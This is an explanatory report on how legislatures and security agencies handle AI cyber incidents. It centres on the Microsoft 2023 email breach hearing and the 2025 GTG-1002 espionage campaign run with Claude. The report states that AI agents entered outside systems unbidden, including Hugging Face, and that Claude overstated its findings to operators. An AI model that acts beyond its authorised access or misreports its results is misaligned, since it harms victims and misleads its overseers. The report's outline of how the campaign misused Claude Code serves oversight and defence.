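# AI cyber incidents, security agencies and legislatures: what oversight hearings can achieve

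## The incidents, the agencies and the committees

An AI cyber incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence model attacks a computer system, enters one without authorization, or is shown in a test to be capable of either. Governments have had to deal with such events since 2025, as the leading companies' models became good enough at programming to do a skilled intruder's work. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers because they build the most capable general-purpose models. Security agencies, the public bodies responsible for intelligence or cyber defence, handle part of the response. Legislatures handle another part, usually through committee hearings, where elected members question witnesses. Committee members rarely discover an incident themselves, so what they can ask about depends on who found it and whom the finder told.

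### Three kinds of incident

Misuse is the familiar kind of AI cyber incident, in which a person or a state uses an AI model to attack computer systems. For instance, spies used Claude, Anthropic's model, to run a hacking campaign in 2025.

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Occasionally there is an agent incident, in which the agent enters an outside system that no one told it to enter. By the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

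A capability finding comes from an evaluation, which is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The evaluation shows that the model can find or exploit weaknesses that matter to national security. A capability finding need not involve a break-in. The main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built in 2026 and whose skill at finding weaknesses raised questions about the US government's classified networks.

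Government learns of these incidents by different routes because victims and developers hold different evidence. A victim of misuse sees an intruder but may be unable to tell that a model did most of the work. The model's developer can see what the attacker asked it to do, but may not know whether the break-in succeeded. American investigators rely heavily on victims. The FBI's *Cyber Strategy* calls victim reporting and the accompanying technical evidence essential to an investigation, though it adds that agents often reach a victim before the victim knows of any problem.

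When an AI agent causes the incident, the developer holds more of the evidence. The victim still sees an intrusion and may well report it to the police, but the explanation is in the agent logs, the developer's stored record of what the agent did, wrote and received. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to test agents, gave the example of booking a flight in the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). He said the final booking can look fine when checked, and only the whole series of steps will show that the agent made a huge mistake along the way. An outsider who wants to know why an agent broke into a company also needs the whole series of steps, and has to get it from the developer.

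A capability finding has no victim who might report it. At first, only whoever ran the test knows about it, whether that is the developer, an outside researcher or a government laboratory. Outside researchers can also come across traces of misuse or of a stray AI agent, but they have no right to see the developer's logs and can seldom establish the full facts on their own.

### Who investigates, who defends, who listens and who tests

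The American division of labour for responding to cyber incidents dates from Presidential Policy Directive 41, which was drafted in 2016 with human attackers in mind. *Justice Department's Role in Cyber Incident Response* (2020), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the directive. It defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the systems or the information on them, and it divides the response to significant incidents into three strands. Threat response means investigating, collecting evidence and identifying who was responsible. Asset response means helping the victim protect its systems and finding others at risk. Intelligence support means piecing together the wider picture.

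AI fits this scheme unevenly. An agent incident meets the definition, which contains nothing about intent. But the Research Service treats the attacker's motive as a key way to distinguish incidents, and it is hard to say whose motive counts when an agent got into a system on its own. A capability finding endangers nothing at the time of the test. It qualifies, if at all, under a note in the directive that vulnerabilities may also count.

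The FBI, part of the Justice Department, leads threat response. It investigates intrusions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and has counterintelligence powers, so it can treat the same break-in as both a crime and espionage. Federal prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges. Many incidents never reach prosecutors. The Congressional Research Service notes that a company may leave an intrusion on its private network to its own investigators or a hired firm.

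The Department of Homeland Security handles asset response through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA describes itself as the operational lead for federal cybersecurity and the national coordinator for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. It defends and advises but does not prosecute.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, meaning foreign communications and data, and protects certain networks at home, which it lists as those of national security systems, the Department of War and the defence industry. The agency is part of the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, and supports troops in the field, according to the NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*. TechTarget's *What is the NSA and how does it work* adds that the agency also comes under the authority of the Director of National Intelligence and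 that its staff make no arrests. A model that finds software vulnerabilities is of interest for both intelligence and defence, because the NSA wants to close vulnerabilities in the networks it protects and may be able to use the same ones to collect intelligence from other networks.

Australia and Britain also combine signals intelligence and cyber defence in one agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, which answers to the defence minister, collects foreign signals intelligence, disrupts offshore cybercrime, and gives security advice to government departments, businesses and individuals. According to ITPro's *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre does work much like CISA's but is a division of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary.

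Testing models is a newer job, done by bodies outside the intelligence agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026. It then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered officials to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists its tasks in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, above all in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Developers can therefore decline to take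 part, and testing a model against a secret network requires another agency. A task force called TRAINS is supposed to connect the centre with the intelligence agencies by bringing its staff together with experts from the NSA, Homeland Security and others. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST.

During 2026 it became less clear whom CAISI answers to, and therefore which official a committee should call to learn what a test found. Formally, the centre answers to the Commerce Secretary. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that three of its senior officials would move to the White House to work under the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.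 Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but both describe a shift towards the White House. Critics fear that the White House might soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being near the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director.

In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with 120 days to produce recommendations. Its remit includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The rules for the companies' incident reports, the notices they send to a public body when something goes wrong, may therefore change soon.

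### How a hearing runs

A committee first needs jurisdiction. Each chamber of Congress assigns subjects to its committees, and an AI cyber incident falls under several. In the House, Homeland Security oversees CISA, Judiciary oversees the FBI, Science oversees NIST, and Armed Services and Intelligence both oversee the NSA. All five may take up the same break-in, or each may leave it to the others. Some members have proposed a single panel for AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report from that month that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a House select panel to protect their own jurisdiction. It also describes the launch of a bipartisan AI caucus that intends to act as a rapid-response group after incidents. However, a caucus is a group of like-minded members and cannot compel anyone to talk to it.

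An inquiry usually starts with a letter to the company or agency that lists questions, sets a deadline and often requests documents. Any member can send one, and any company can answer it vaguely. A chair's letter carries more weight because the chair may be able to follow it with a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. The chair of the House Oversight committee, for example, can issue one at will after consulting the senior member of the other party. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, published in the National Law Review, says this requirement imposes "little meaningful limitation". Enforcing a subpoena against someone who refuses to comply is a separate and slower process.

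The majority party therefore matters a great deal. Republicans held both chambers through 2025 and 2026, so they chose the hearings and controlled the subpoenas. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and promised many hearings and subpoenas, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *'Lawyer up': Democrats seize Congress, plot ways to rein in Trump* (2026). They take over when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Holland & Knight's *The Table Is Set* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, warns that inquiries Democrats began from the minority will then gain force.

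If the committee goes ahead, it invites witnesses, most of whom come willingly. Each submits a written statement beforehand and gives a short spoken summary at the hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the U.S. Senate* (2010). House rules then give each member five minutes to question each witness, although a committee may allow longer questioning by members or staff, according to the same office's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*. Five minutes is very little time to discuss agent logs, and it includes the witness's answers. A witness who explains at length uses up the member's turn, and the next member may well change the subject.

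After the hearing, staff draft further questions, known as questions for the record, and the witnesses reply in writing. A company can check its logs before it replies, which helps accuracy, but its lawyers can also go over every word, which can make the answers less candid. Heitshusen, a specialist on Congress at the Research Service, writes that the printed record may include these replies and letters from people who did not appear at the hearing. Committees commonly print a transcript but do not have to. Some also publish a report with findings and recommendations, though many hearings do not lead to one.

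### Open hearings and closed briefings

An open hearing takes place in public, with testimony on the record. A closed briefing is a private session for legislators, sometimes classified, and those who attend may not be free to repeat what they heard. A formal hearing can also be closed, but the members have to vote for it, under conditions that the Congressional Research Service (2026) traces to House Rule XI and Senate Rule XXVI. National security is the obvious ground for closing a hearing. Frontier developers have many commercial secrets, and the Senate rule also covers some of those that a company gave the government in confidence.

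The House and Senate intelligence committees work mostly in private, while most other committees work in public by default. They oversee the NSA and the other intelligence agencies, which the National Security Act requires to keep them "fully and currently informed" of their activities. Private developers have no such duty to these committees. If the NSA learns something alarming from a model, the intelligence committees can expect to hear about it, but the members who write technology law may hear much less.

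There are good reasons for secrecy here, because a public account of which weakness a model found, and in which network, would help the next attacker. But secrecy also means that nobody outside the room can check what officials told the members, or whether the members asked useful questions. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and a senior Pentagon official in charge of AI policy would frame model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. If he is right, officials will discuss more of these incidents in closed briefings.

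Other countries divide oversight differently. In Australia, an official called the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has complete access to the Australian Signals Directorate's records and can require evidence. Parliament's joint intelligence committee reviews the Directorate's administration, spending and governing law, and matters that either chamber or a minister refers to it. The Directorate also appears at Senate Estimates, the regular public sessions in which senators question officials about their budgets and, in practice, about current events. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ largely in private, while the Commons science committee can publicly question the ministry responsible for the AI Security Institute.

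### What a hearing can achieve

One might reasonably hope for four things from a hearing, and each calls for different evidence. A new fact is the easiest to recognise, because it is one the public did not already have from the developer, an agency or the press. By that standard, much testimony is repetition. Facts that members learn in a closed briefing may be just as valuable to them, but outsiders can rarely confirm that the briefing contained any.

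A witness may also make a commitment, which is most useful when it names an action and a date, so that the committee can call the witness back. Developers also make commitments outside hearings. In September 2026 several signed a voluntary White House accord. According to the Hindustan Times, they promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, but a committee can at least ask in public how the work is going.

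The effect of pressure is harder to establish. A company may tighten its controls, or an agency may open an inquiry, because a hearing is coming, without promising anything. But after a serious incident, customers, reporters and staff also press the company, so the timing of a change alone does little to prove that the hearing caused it. Sometimes it is clear that pressure has failed. Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing them in November.

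Passing a law takes the longest. A bill must pass both chambers and then go to the president, and Trump has promised to veto bills he opposes, though he says he is open to deals. Sponsors have often drafted their bill before the hearing, so the testimony may not have influenced a law that follows it. Better evidence of influence is a clause added to the draft after the witness spoke, or a vote that changed afterwards.

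## Microsoft's 2023 email breach: a hearing that followed an independent investigation

In 2023 a hacking group linked to China read the email of senior American officials on Microsoft's servers. A government-appointed board investigated for seven months, and a House committee then used its report to question Microsoft's president. The case predates the AI incidents, and the board lost all its members in January 2025. The case is still a useful benchmark because the committee could start from facts the board had already established.

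### How the group got in, and who noticed

Microsoft hosts email for many organisations through Exchange Online. A user who logs in receives a token, a piece of data that identifies the user to the server, and Microsoft signs each token with a secret key so that the server can recognise it as genuine. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a key that Microsoft created in 2016. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the key should have worked only for consumer accounts, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But the company still replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after a large outage linked to that process. A separate flaw meant that the consumer key also worked for company and government accounts, so the group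 could get into practically any Exchange Online mailbox.

The group was reading mail by mid-May 2023 and may have started earlier, since the standard logs went back only 30 days. Microsoft eventually counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The group got into the mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, Daniel Kritenbrink, and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its key could have opened almost any account, and Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to avoid detection.

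The State Department was the first victim to notice the breach. Its security staff saw odd activity in the mail system on 15 June, and the next day an alert they had built, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The department called Microsoft that day. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or infected devices, and it took ten days to realise that someone was forging tokens with a Microsoft key. The State Department's alert used a log of every access to a mailbox, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had bought one. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that it was also a victim, but the department could not look back at what the intruders had done, because Microsoft had not kept the detailed logs for customers without the licence.

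The agencies depended on Microsoft for much of what they learned. CISA already had staff at the State Department on a routine search for intruders. Microsoft delayed contacting CISA until it was surer of the cause, and in the end CISA approached Microsoft. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and law and contracts limited what it could tell the agencies without the victims' consent. The FBI received a list of the American accounts on 10 July. Some victims had mistaken Microsoft's warnings for spam. Bacon got an email telling him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and learned from the FBI a month later that someone had broken into his account.

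### The board and its investigation

The Cyber Safety Review Board was an advisory body in the Department of Homeland Security, set up in 2022 under an executive order from President Biden. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* describes a mix of government and private members with a direct path to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the president. Of the twelve members who took part in the Microsoft review, eight were officials from bodies including the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Justice Department. The other four came from a bank, the telecoms company Verizon, a policy group and a non-profit security centre.

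Congress had never established the board in law, so it had no subpoena power and could obtain only what companies and agencies chose to give it. The board thanked Microsoft for cooperating fully.

Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas assigned the case to the board on 11 August 2023, a month after Microsoft disclosed the breach. The board asked for briefings and documents and heard from 20 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments, the FBI, the NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. Its report is dated 20 March 2024. Mayorkas delivered it to the president, as beSpacific's *Cyber Safety Review Board Releases Report on Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* notes, and the department published it in April.

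One episode shows what the board could do by asking. In September 2023 Microsoft announced on its blog that the group probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. In November the company admitted to the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it left the post unchanged. The board kept asking when the correction would come, and at one point Microsoft answered that describing its deliberations would disclose legally privileged information. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, when the board had almost finished its review. No law had forced it to, though the prospect of reading about the uncorrected post in a government report must have helped.

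The board concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Rival cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, kept records of many of the tokens it issued so that it could detect forged ones. Microsoft had also let an engineer from a company it had bought connect a compromised laptop to its network, which let the same group in during 2021. While the review was under way, Microsoft disclosed that Russian intelligence had got into its executives' email by other means.

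Microsoft could not explain how or when the group stole the key. Nine months after the discovery, it was still working through 46 hypotheses, one of which involved a quantum computer, and it did not have the logs to determine which was correct. Without knowing how the group got in, Microsoft could not be sure that it had closed that route or that the group had taken only one key.

The report makes 25 recommendations. Microsoft's chief executive and directors should publish a plan for security reforms with specific dates, and consider holding back new features until they have made substantial improvements. Cloud companies should give customers their security logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. They should tell the government about any intrusion they suspect a foreign state carried out, even where no law requires it, and promptly correct false statements. CISA should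 check every year which protections the big providers have adopted, publish the results, and name any company that refuses to answer.

### Brad Smith before the committee

The leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to testify in response to the board's report, according to *House Homeland Security sets June date to hear from Microsoft's Brad Smith* (Friedman, 2024). He testified under oath on 13 June 2024 as the only witness. The official transcript, *A Cascade of Security Failures* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), begins with the chairman, Mark Green, placing the report in the record.

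The report had largely established what happened, so members could ask why it happened and what Microsoft was doing about it. Clay Higgins asked why Microsoft had left a false explanation on its website for six months. Smith said his staff had told him that only a theory about the cause had changed, and that the change gave customers nothing to act on. Higgins did not accept that, and the board had already rejected Microsoft's claim that the errors were immaterial. A few minutes later Smith told another member that Microsoft should have updated the post again. Troy Carter asked why the company had charged for the logs that exposed the intruders. Smith said he wished Microsoft had moved faster, and that business customers would now get six months of logs at no additional cost. When Shri Thanedar raised the compromised laptop, Smith conceded that the checks on acquired companies had been inadequate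 and said a new deputy security chief would oversee them.

Smith accepted responsibility for every finding in the report and apologised to those affected. But he disputed a conclusion that mattered to the board, that Microsoft had drifted away from the policy of its founder, Bill Gates, who told staff in 2002 to choose security over new features. When Robert Menendez asked whether the company had drifted in this way, Smith said no. In his view, other employees had come to rely too much on the company's growing teams of security specialists. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) says he accepted responsibility at times while deflecting criticism of the company's practices, which is a fair reading of the transcript.

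On the morning of the hearing, the news organisation ProPublica reported that a Microsoft employee had warned his superiors about a flaw that Russian hackers later used to spy on federal agencies in the SolarWinds campaign of 2020. Seth Magaziner asked Smith whether his earlier Senate testimony about when Microsoft learned of the flaw had been wrong. Smith said he had not had a chance to read the article. When Delia Ramirez tried again, he suggested that they could have a better-informed conversation in a week. That may well have been true, but the committee had an official finding it could use to contradict him only on the email breach, and the questioning about the flaw got no further.

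Even with a report to work from, members spent much of the hearing on other subjects, including rural hospitals, deepfakes and the coming elections. Carlos Gimenez used his five minutes to ask about Microsoft's business in China. Green also told members that if Smith said an answer required a secure room, they should accept that and ask something else, since only Smith would know. This was sensible, because the Chinese and Russian governments were presumably watching, but it let the witness decide which questions he would answer in public.

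### What Microsoft promised

In his written testimony, *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, Smith (2024) promised to act on all 16 recommendations that applied to Microsoft and to keep the committee informed of progress. He said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on security, and he invited CISA to the company's headquarters to inspect the work. Menendez asked whether Microsoft would publish its deadlines, as the board had recommended. Smith said yes, but that the company and CISA would have to assess how much detail to publish, because the Russian government could read it too.

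The clearest new fact from the hearing was about executive pay. The day before, Microsoft's directors had decided that security would determine a third of the individual performance element of senior executives' bonuses. Magaziner asked how big that element was. Smith guessed 15 to 20 percent of cash pay, which would make the security portion roughly 5 to 7 percent, or a smaller percentage if shares are counted as pay. Magaziner also suggested a way to recover bonuses later, since a security failure may take years to be discovered. Smith said some details were still undecided.

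Microsoft announced on 3 May that pay would depend partly on security, a month after the board's report and before the press reported a hearing date. The hearing therefore probably didn't prompt the bonus plan, though it may have sped up the details. Its connection to the free logs is even weaker. Carter himself noted that Microsoft had announced them in the summer of 2023 and made them available to all federal customers by February 2024.

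Most of the early evidence that Microsoft delivered on the rest comes from people with a stake in the matter. Smith reported significant progress on replacing keys automatically. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited Microsoft with "significant effort" to improve its security. He had served on the board as the NSA's director of cybersecurity, so his opinion carries some weight, but he wrote two months before the hearing and could not have been judging the promises Smith made there. A firmer answer would need the yearly public check that the board wanted from CISA, or a second review by the board.

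### The conflict-of-interest objection

At the hearing, Marjorie Taylor Greene asked Smith whether Microsoft's competitors sat on the board. He said they did, and that it was probably a mistake to appoint people who work for competitors of the company under review. A competitor could learn how Microsoft's defences work, or help write criticism that the competitor's sales staff would then quote to customers.

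Magaziner replied that the competitors had recused themselves from the findings, the final report and the recommendations. The report's list of participating members partly supports him, as it includes nobody from Google, Amazon or Oracle. Recusal does not remove the whole problem, however, because those three companies briefed the board and the report presents their practices as examples for Microsoft to follow. Smith did not believe the board had shown Microsoft what the companies said about themselves. Officials can have conflicts too, since the FBI, CISA and the NSA all helped respond to the breach and then had members on the board that reviewed it. In Senate testimony that January, Herr (2024) had named independence from both industry and government interests among the qualities the board's design should secure.

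Smith also warned that the next company might be less willing to share everything. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, had heard similar predictions that questioning Microsoft in public would discourage others from cooperating. He answered that obstruction would bring scrutiny from the committee and speed up proposals to give the board stronger powers. That threat is credible only if Congress is prepared to pass such a law.

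### What became of the board

In January 2025 the incoming Trump administration removed the members of every Homeland Security advisory committee, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes the acting secretary's memo, which gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". According to HackSignal's *Trump Dismantles DHS Cybersecurity Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Campaign*, the board was then halfway through an inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against nine American telecoms companies.

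In February the department's nominee for deputy secretary, Troy Edgar, told senators that it planned to bring the board back "at the right time", MeriTalk reported. In May four Democratic senators urged the department to re-establish it (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). The department did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked about their letter. A leading House Republican on cybersecurity had also asked the department to review the board's activities. The senators could do little more than write, because the board was based on an executive order and they had no statute to invoke.

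Trump's Super Intelligence Force is not an obvious substitute, because reviewing how AI companies report breaches is different from reconstructing a single breach and publishing the result. Outside researchers did some of that work after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Australia held a rapid review after its Medicare portal breach.

A permanent review board for AI incidents would face the same difficulties as the board that reviewed the Microsoft breach, but more severely. Without subpoena power, it would get the agent logs only if the developer agreed. Many of the people best able to interpret those logs work for the developer or one of its few competitors, so a strict recusal rule could leave the board short of expertise. Hiring permanent technical staff would help, and a statute could give the board subpoena power and some protection from dismissal.

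## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude and the House hearing

In December 2025, two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee, which had questioned Brad Smith eighteen months earlier, held a hearing prompted by a spying campaign run with Claude. No review board had investigated the campaign first. The members relied mainly on a report by Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed the main witness.

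### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it on 13 November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins but did not name the victims.

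The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, and built software around it to assign tasks and track the results. A human operator chose a target, and Claude mapped its systems and looked for vulnerabilities. If the operator approved, Claude then broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review. The hacking tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers also use.

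Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, judging by the volume and speed of the requests. That percentage seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people did the hardest part, which was building the software around Claude. In a shorter post under the same title, Anthropic first claimed thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The first figure was probably hundreds of times too high, though no human hacker could match even the corrected rate.

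Claude's errors made it less useful to the group. It often overstated its findings, and it produced passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public. The operators had to check the results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Still, people had directed the intrusions much more closely in a case Anthropic reported that summer.

### Whom Anthropic told

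Anthropic could follow the group from target to target, so the government's first detailed information about the campaign may well have come from the company. Intelligence agencies may already have been watching the group by other means, but they would presumably have needed Anthropic's help to see what the group was doing in its Claude accounts.

Little is public about which officials learned of the campaign, or when. Anthropic wrote that in the ten days after detection it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. Some officials therefore probably heard about the campaign in September, at least six weeks before the public did. But Anthropic did not name these authorities in its report, or say which country they belonged to. In written testimony in December, it added that it had shared information about the threat with the US government,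 but did not say when or with which agency.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) did not cite any agency's confirmation either. All twelve footnotes in its letter of invitation to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cite Anthropic's report or a Wall Street Journal article from the same day.

### The argument over evidence

Security researchers quickly complained that they could not check Anthropic's claims. Its report listed no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the fingerprints of their files. A good report on a break-in usually includes these, and *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that they are hard evidence other defenders can use to look for the same attack. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing tools could already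 detect the techniques it described. Some went further and called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to publish them. This may be reasonable, because published indicators also show the hackers what to change. But sharing them privately did not directly help hospitals or small companies without such agreements, or independent researchers who wanted to test the claims.

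Publishing the indicators could have helped show that the break-ins happened, and perhaps who was behind them, but not how much of the work Claude did. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up or how often humans had to step in. To answer her, Anthropic would have to release some of the group's requests and Claude's output, or let someone independent examine them.

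The case for Chinese involvement is also hard to assess from outside. Klein pointed to overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, and to targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently paused for a Chinese holiday. The hours alone are weak evidence, since many people share a time zone and a careful group could fake its schedule. The infrastructure overlaps should be much stronger evidence, but Klein said he could not reveal everything that pointed to China.

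Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a big American model, whose developer was likely to catch them, instead of a private one of their own. She suggested they may have wanted the US government to see what they could do.

### The letter and the hearing

The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and the chairmen of the two subcommittees wrote to Amodei on 26 November, asking him to testify on 17 December. Their letter summarised Anthropic's report at length but listed no questions and requested no documents. He would be the first Anthropic executive to appear before Congress about the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025).

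Anthropic sent Logan Graham instead of Amodei. Graham leads its Frontier Red Team, which studies how people could misuse its models. He testified under oath alongside Royal Hansen, a security vice-president at Google; Eddy Zervigon, chief executive of the encryption company Quantum XChange; and Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor. No government official testified, but Bennie Thompson wrote in his opening statement that he hoped to question CISA officials soon.

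The hearing covered many topics besides the campaign. The House Homeland Security Committee's news release, *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats* (2025), gives the subject as threats from AI, quantum computing and large-scale cloud services, and the use of the same technology in defence. The committee's official transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), also includes exchanges on immigration, data centres and the Texas power grid.

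Seth Magaziner asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the campaign. Graham said the group had put considerable resources into evading the company's checks. Magaziner thought that a request to look for vulnerabilities ought to raise an alarm instantly. That is difficult because security staff make the same request to protect their own systems. When Magaziner then asked what regulation was needed, Hansen described a framework that Google had published, and Magaziner's time ran out.

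Morgan Luttrell asked whether software or a person had found the campaign. Graham said an automated check had raised an alarm and staff had then investigated. Luttrell also asked whether the hackers were still hiding inside the program, and Graham explained that nobody had broken into Anthropic itself.

Two members asked about the government's role and learned little. Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA can see when someone misuses an AI tool, and Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. Josh Brecheen asked which division of the department had worked with Anthropic, so that he could thank it. An answer would have put on record at least one government body that Anthropic had dealt with, but Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. The printed record contains no reply, though he may have sent one privately.

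Shri Thanedar and Magaziner used the campaign to attack President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Graham's testimony helped their argument, because Anthropic favours strict export controls. He argued in his written statement that the controls had held back China's own models, so the hackers "had to use" Anthropic's systems, where the company could catch them. This is hard to reconcile with Saade's view that such a group could have used a private model, but nobody at the hearing pointed this out.

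Nobody at the hearing asked how many of the targets were American, though a homeland security committee had good reason to. Magaziner called the campaign the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", and Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, called it an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Graham's written statement refers to "foreign governments and global companies". Some of the companies may well have been American, but the wording suggests that the government agencies were not.

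### What the testimony added

| Subject | Anthropic's report, November | Klein in CyberScoop, November | Graham's testimony, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Not given | Not given | Within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity |
| Means of detection | The sustained activity set off detection | Not given | An automated check, then a human investigation |
| Work done by Claude | 80 to 90 percent of tactical work | Work that would have taken about ten people | The work of a ten-person team under one operator |
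| Government targets | Agencies in several countries | Not given | "Foreign governments" |
| Grounds for blaming China | Not given | Infrastructure, behaviour, choice of targets, working hours, a holiday | Much the same, plus lunch breaks |
| Authorities told | "Relevant authorities" | Not given | The US government, with no agency named |

The clearest new fact was the two-week delay, which gives some idea of how long a well-resourced group could use Claude before Anthropic noticed. The press had reported the ten-person estimate and most of the grounds for blaming China a month earlier. Graham repeated them under oath, which makes lying riskier, but no member asked for the evidence behind them or suggested that committee staff examine it in private.

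Hansen did offer some support for the wider claim that state hackers were moving beyond asking chatbots for advice. He said Google had found malicious software that used language models to write harmful scripts and disguise its own code during an attack. He described this as an early development. The finding doesn't directly show whether Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is accurate.

Written questions could have filled some of the gaps. The committee was sending them by February 2026, but the only one for Graham in the printed record was about how AI safety measures would carry over to quantum computing. In his answer, he repeated three of Anthropic's requests to Congress: a permanent legal basis for CAISI, formal channels for sharing threat intelligence, and stronger export controls on chips.

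### After the hearing

Ogles ended the hearing by proposing a bipartisan working group that would report back to the committee. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* mentioned the idea as a possible next step. Ogles promised to contact each witness himself but set no date for the group to start.

Thanedar wanted Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for ten years. The law gives companies some protection from liability when they share information about threats, and it was due to expire on 30 January 2026. Coates and Hansen backed a renewal. The law had supporters before GTG-1002 became public, so its renewal would be poor evidence that the hearing changed minds.

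Some later contact between Anthropic and Congress was private. CyberScoop and The Hill reported that in 2026 Graham helped lead a closed briefing for House members, and that Anthropic and OpenAI held another for the Homeland Security Committee. By then members were asking about Claude Mythos, and Ogles was planning a hearing related to it.

Anthropic also continued to publish accounts of misuse, releasing *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026* on 1 September 2026. Beside it, Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 labels in the style of GTG-1002, but not GTG-1002 itself. Readers cannot tell from the labels alone how many of the cases involved a state.

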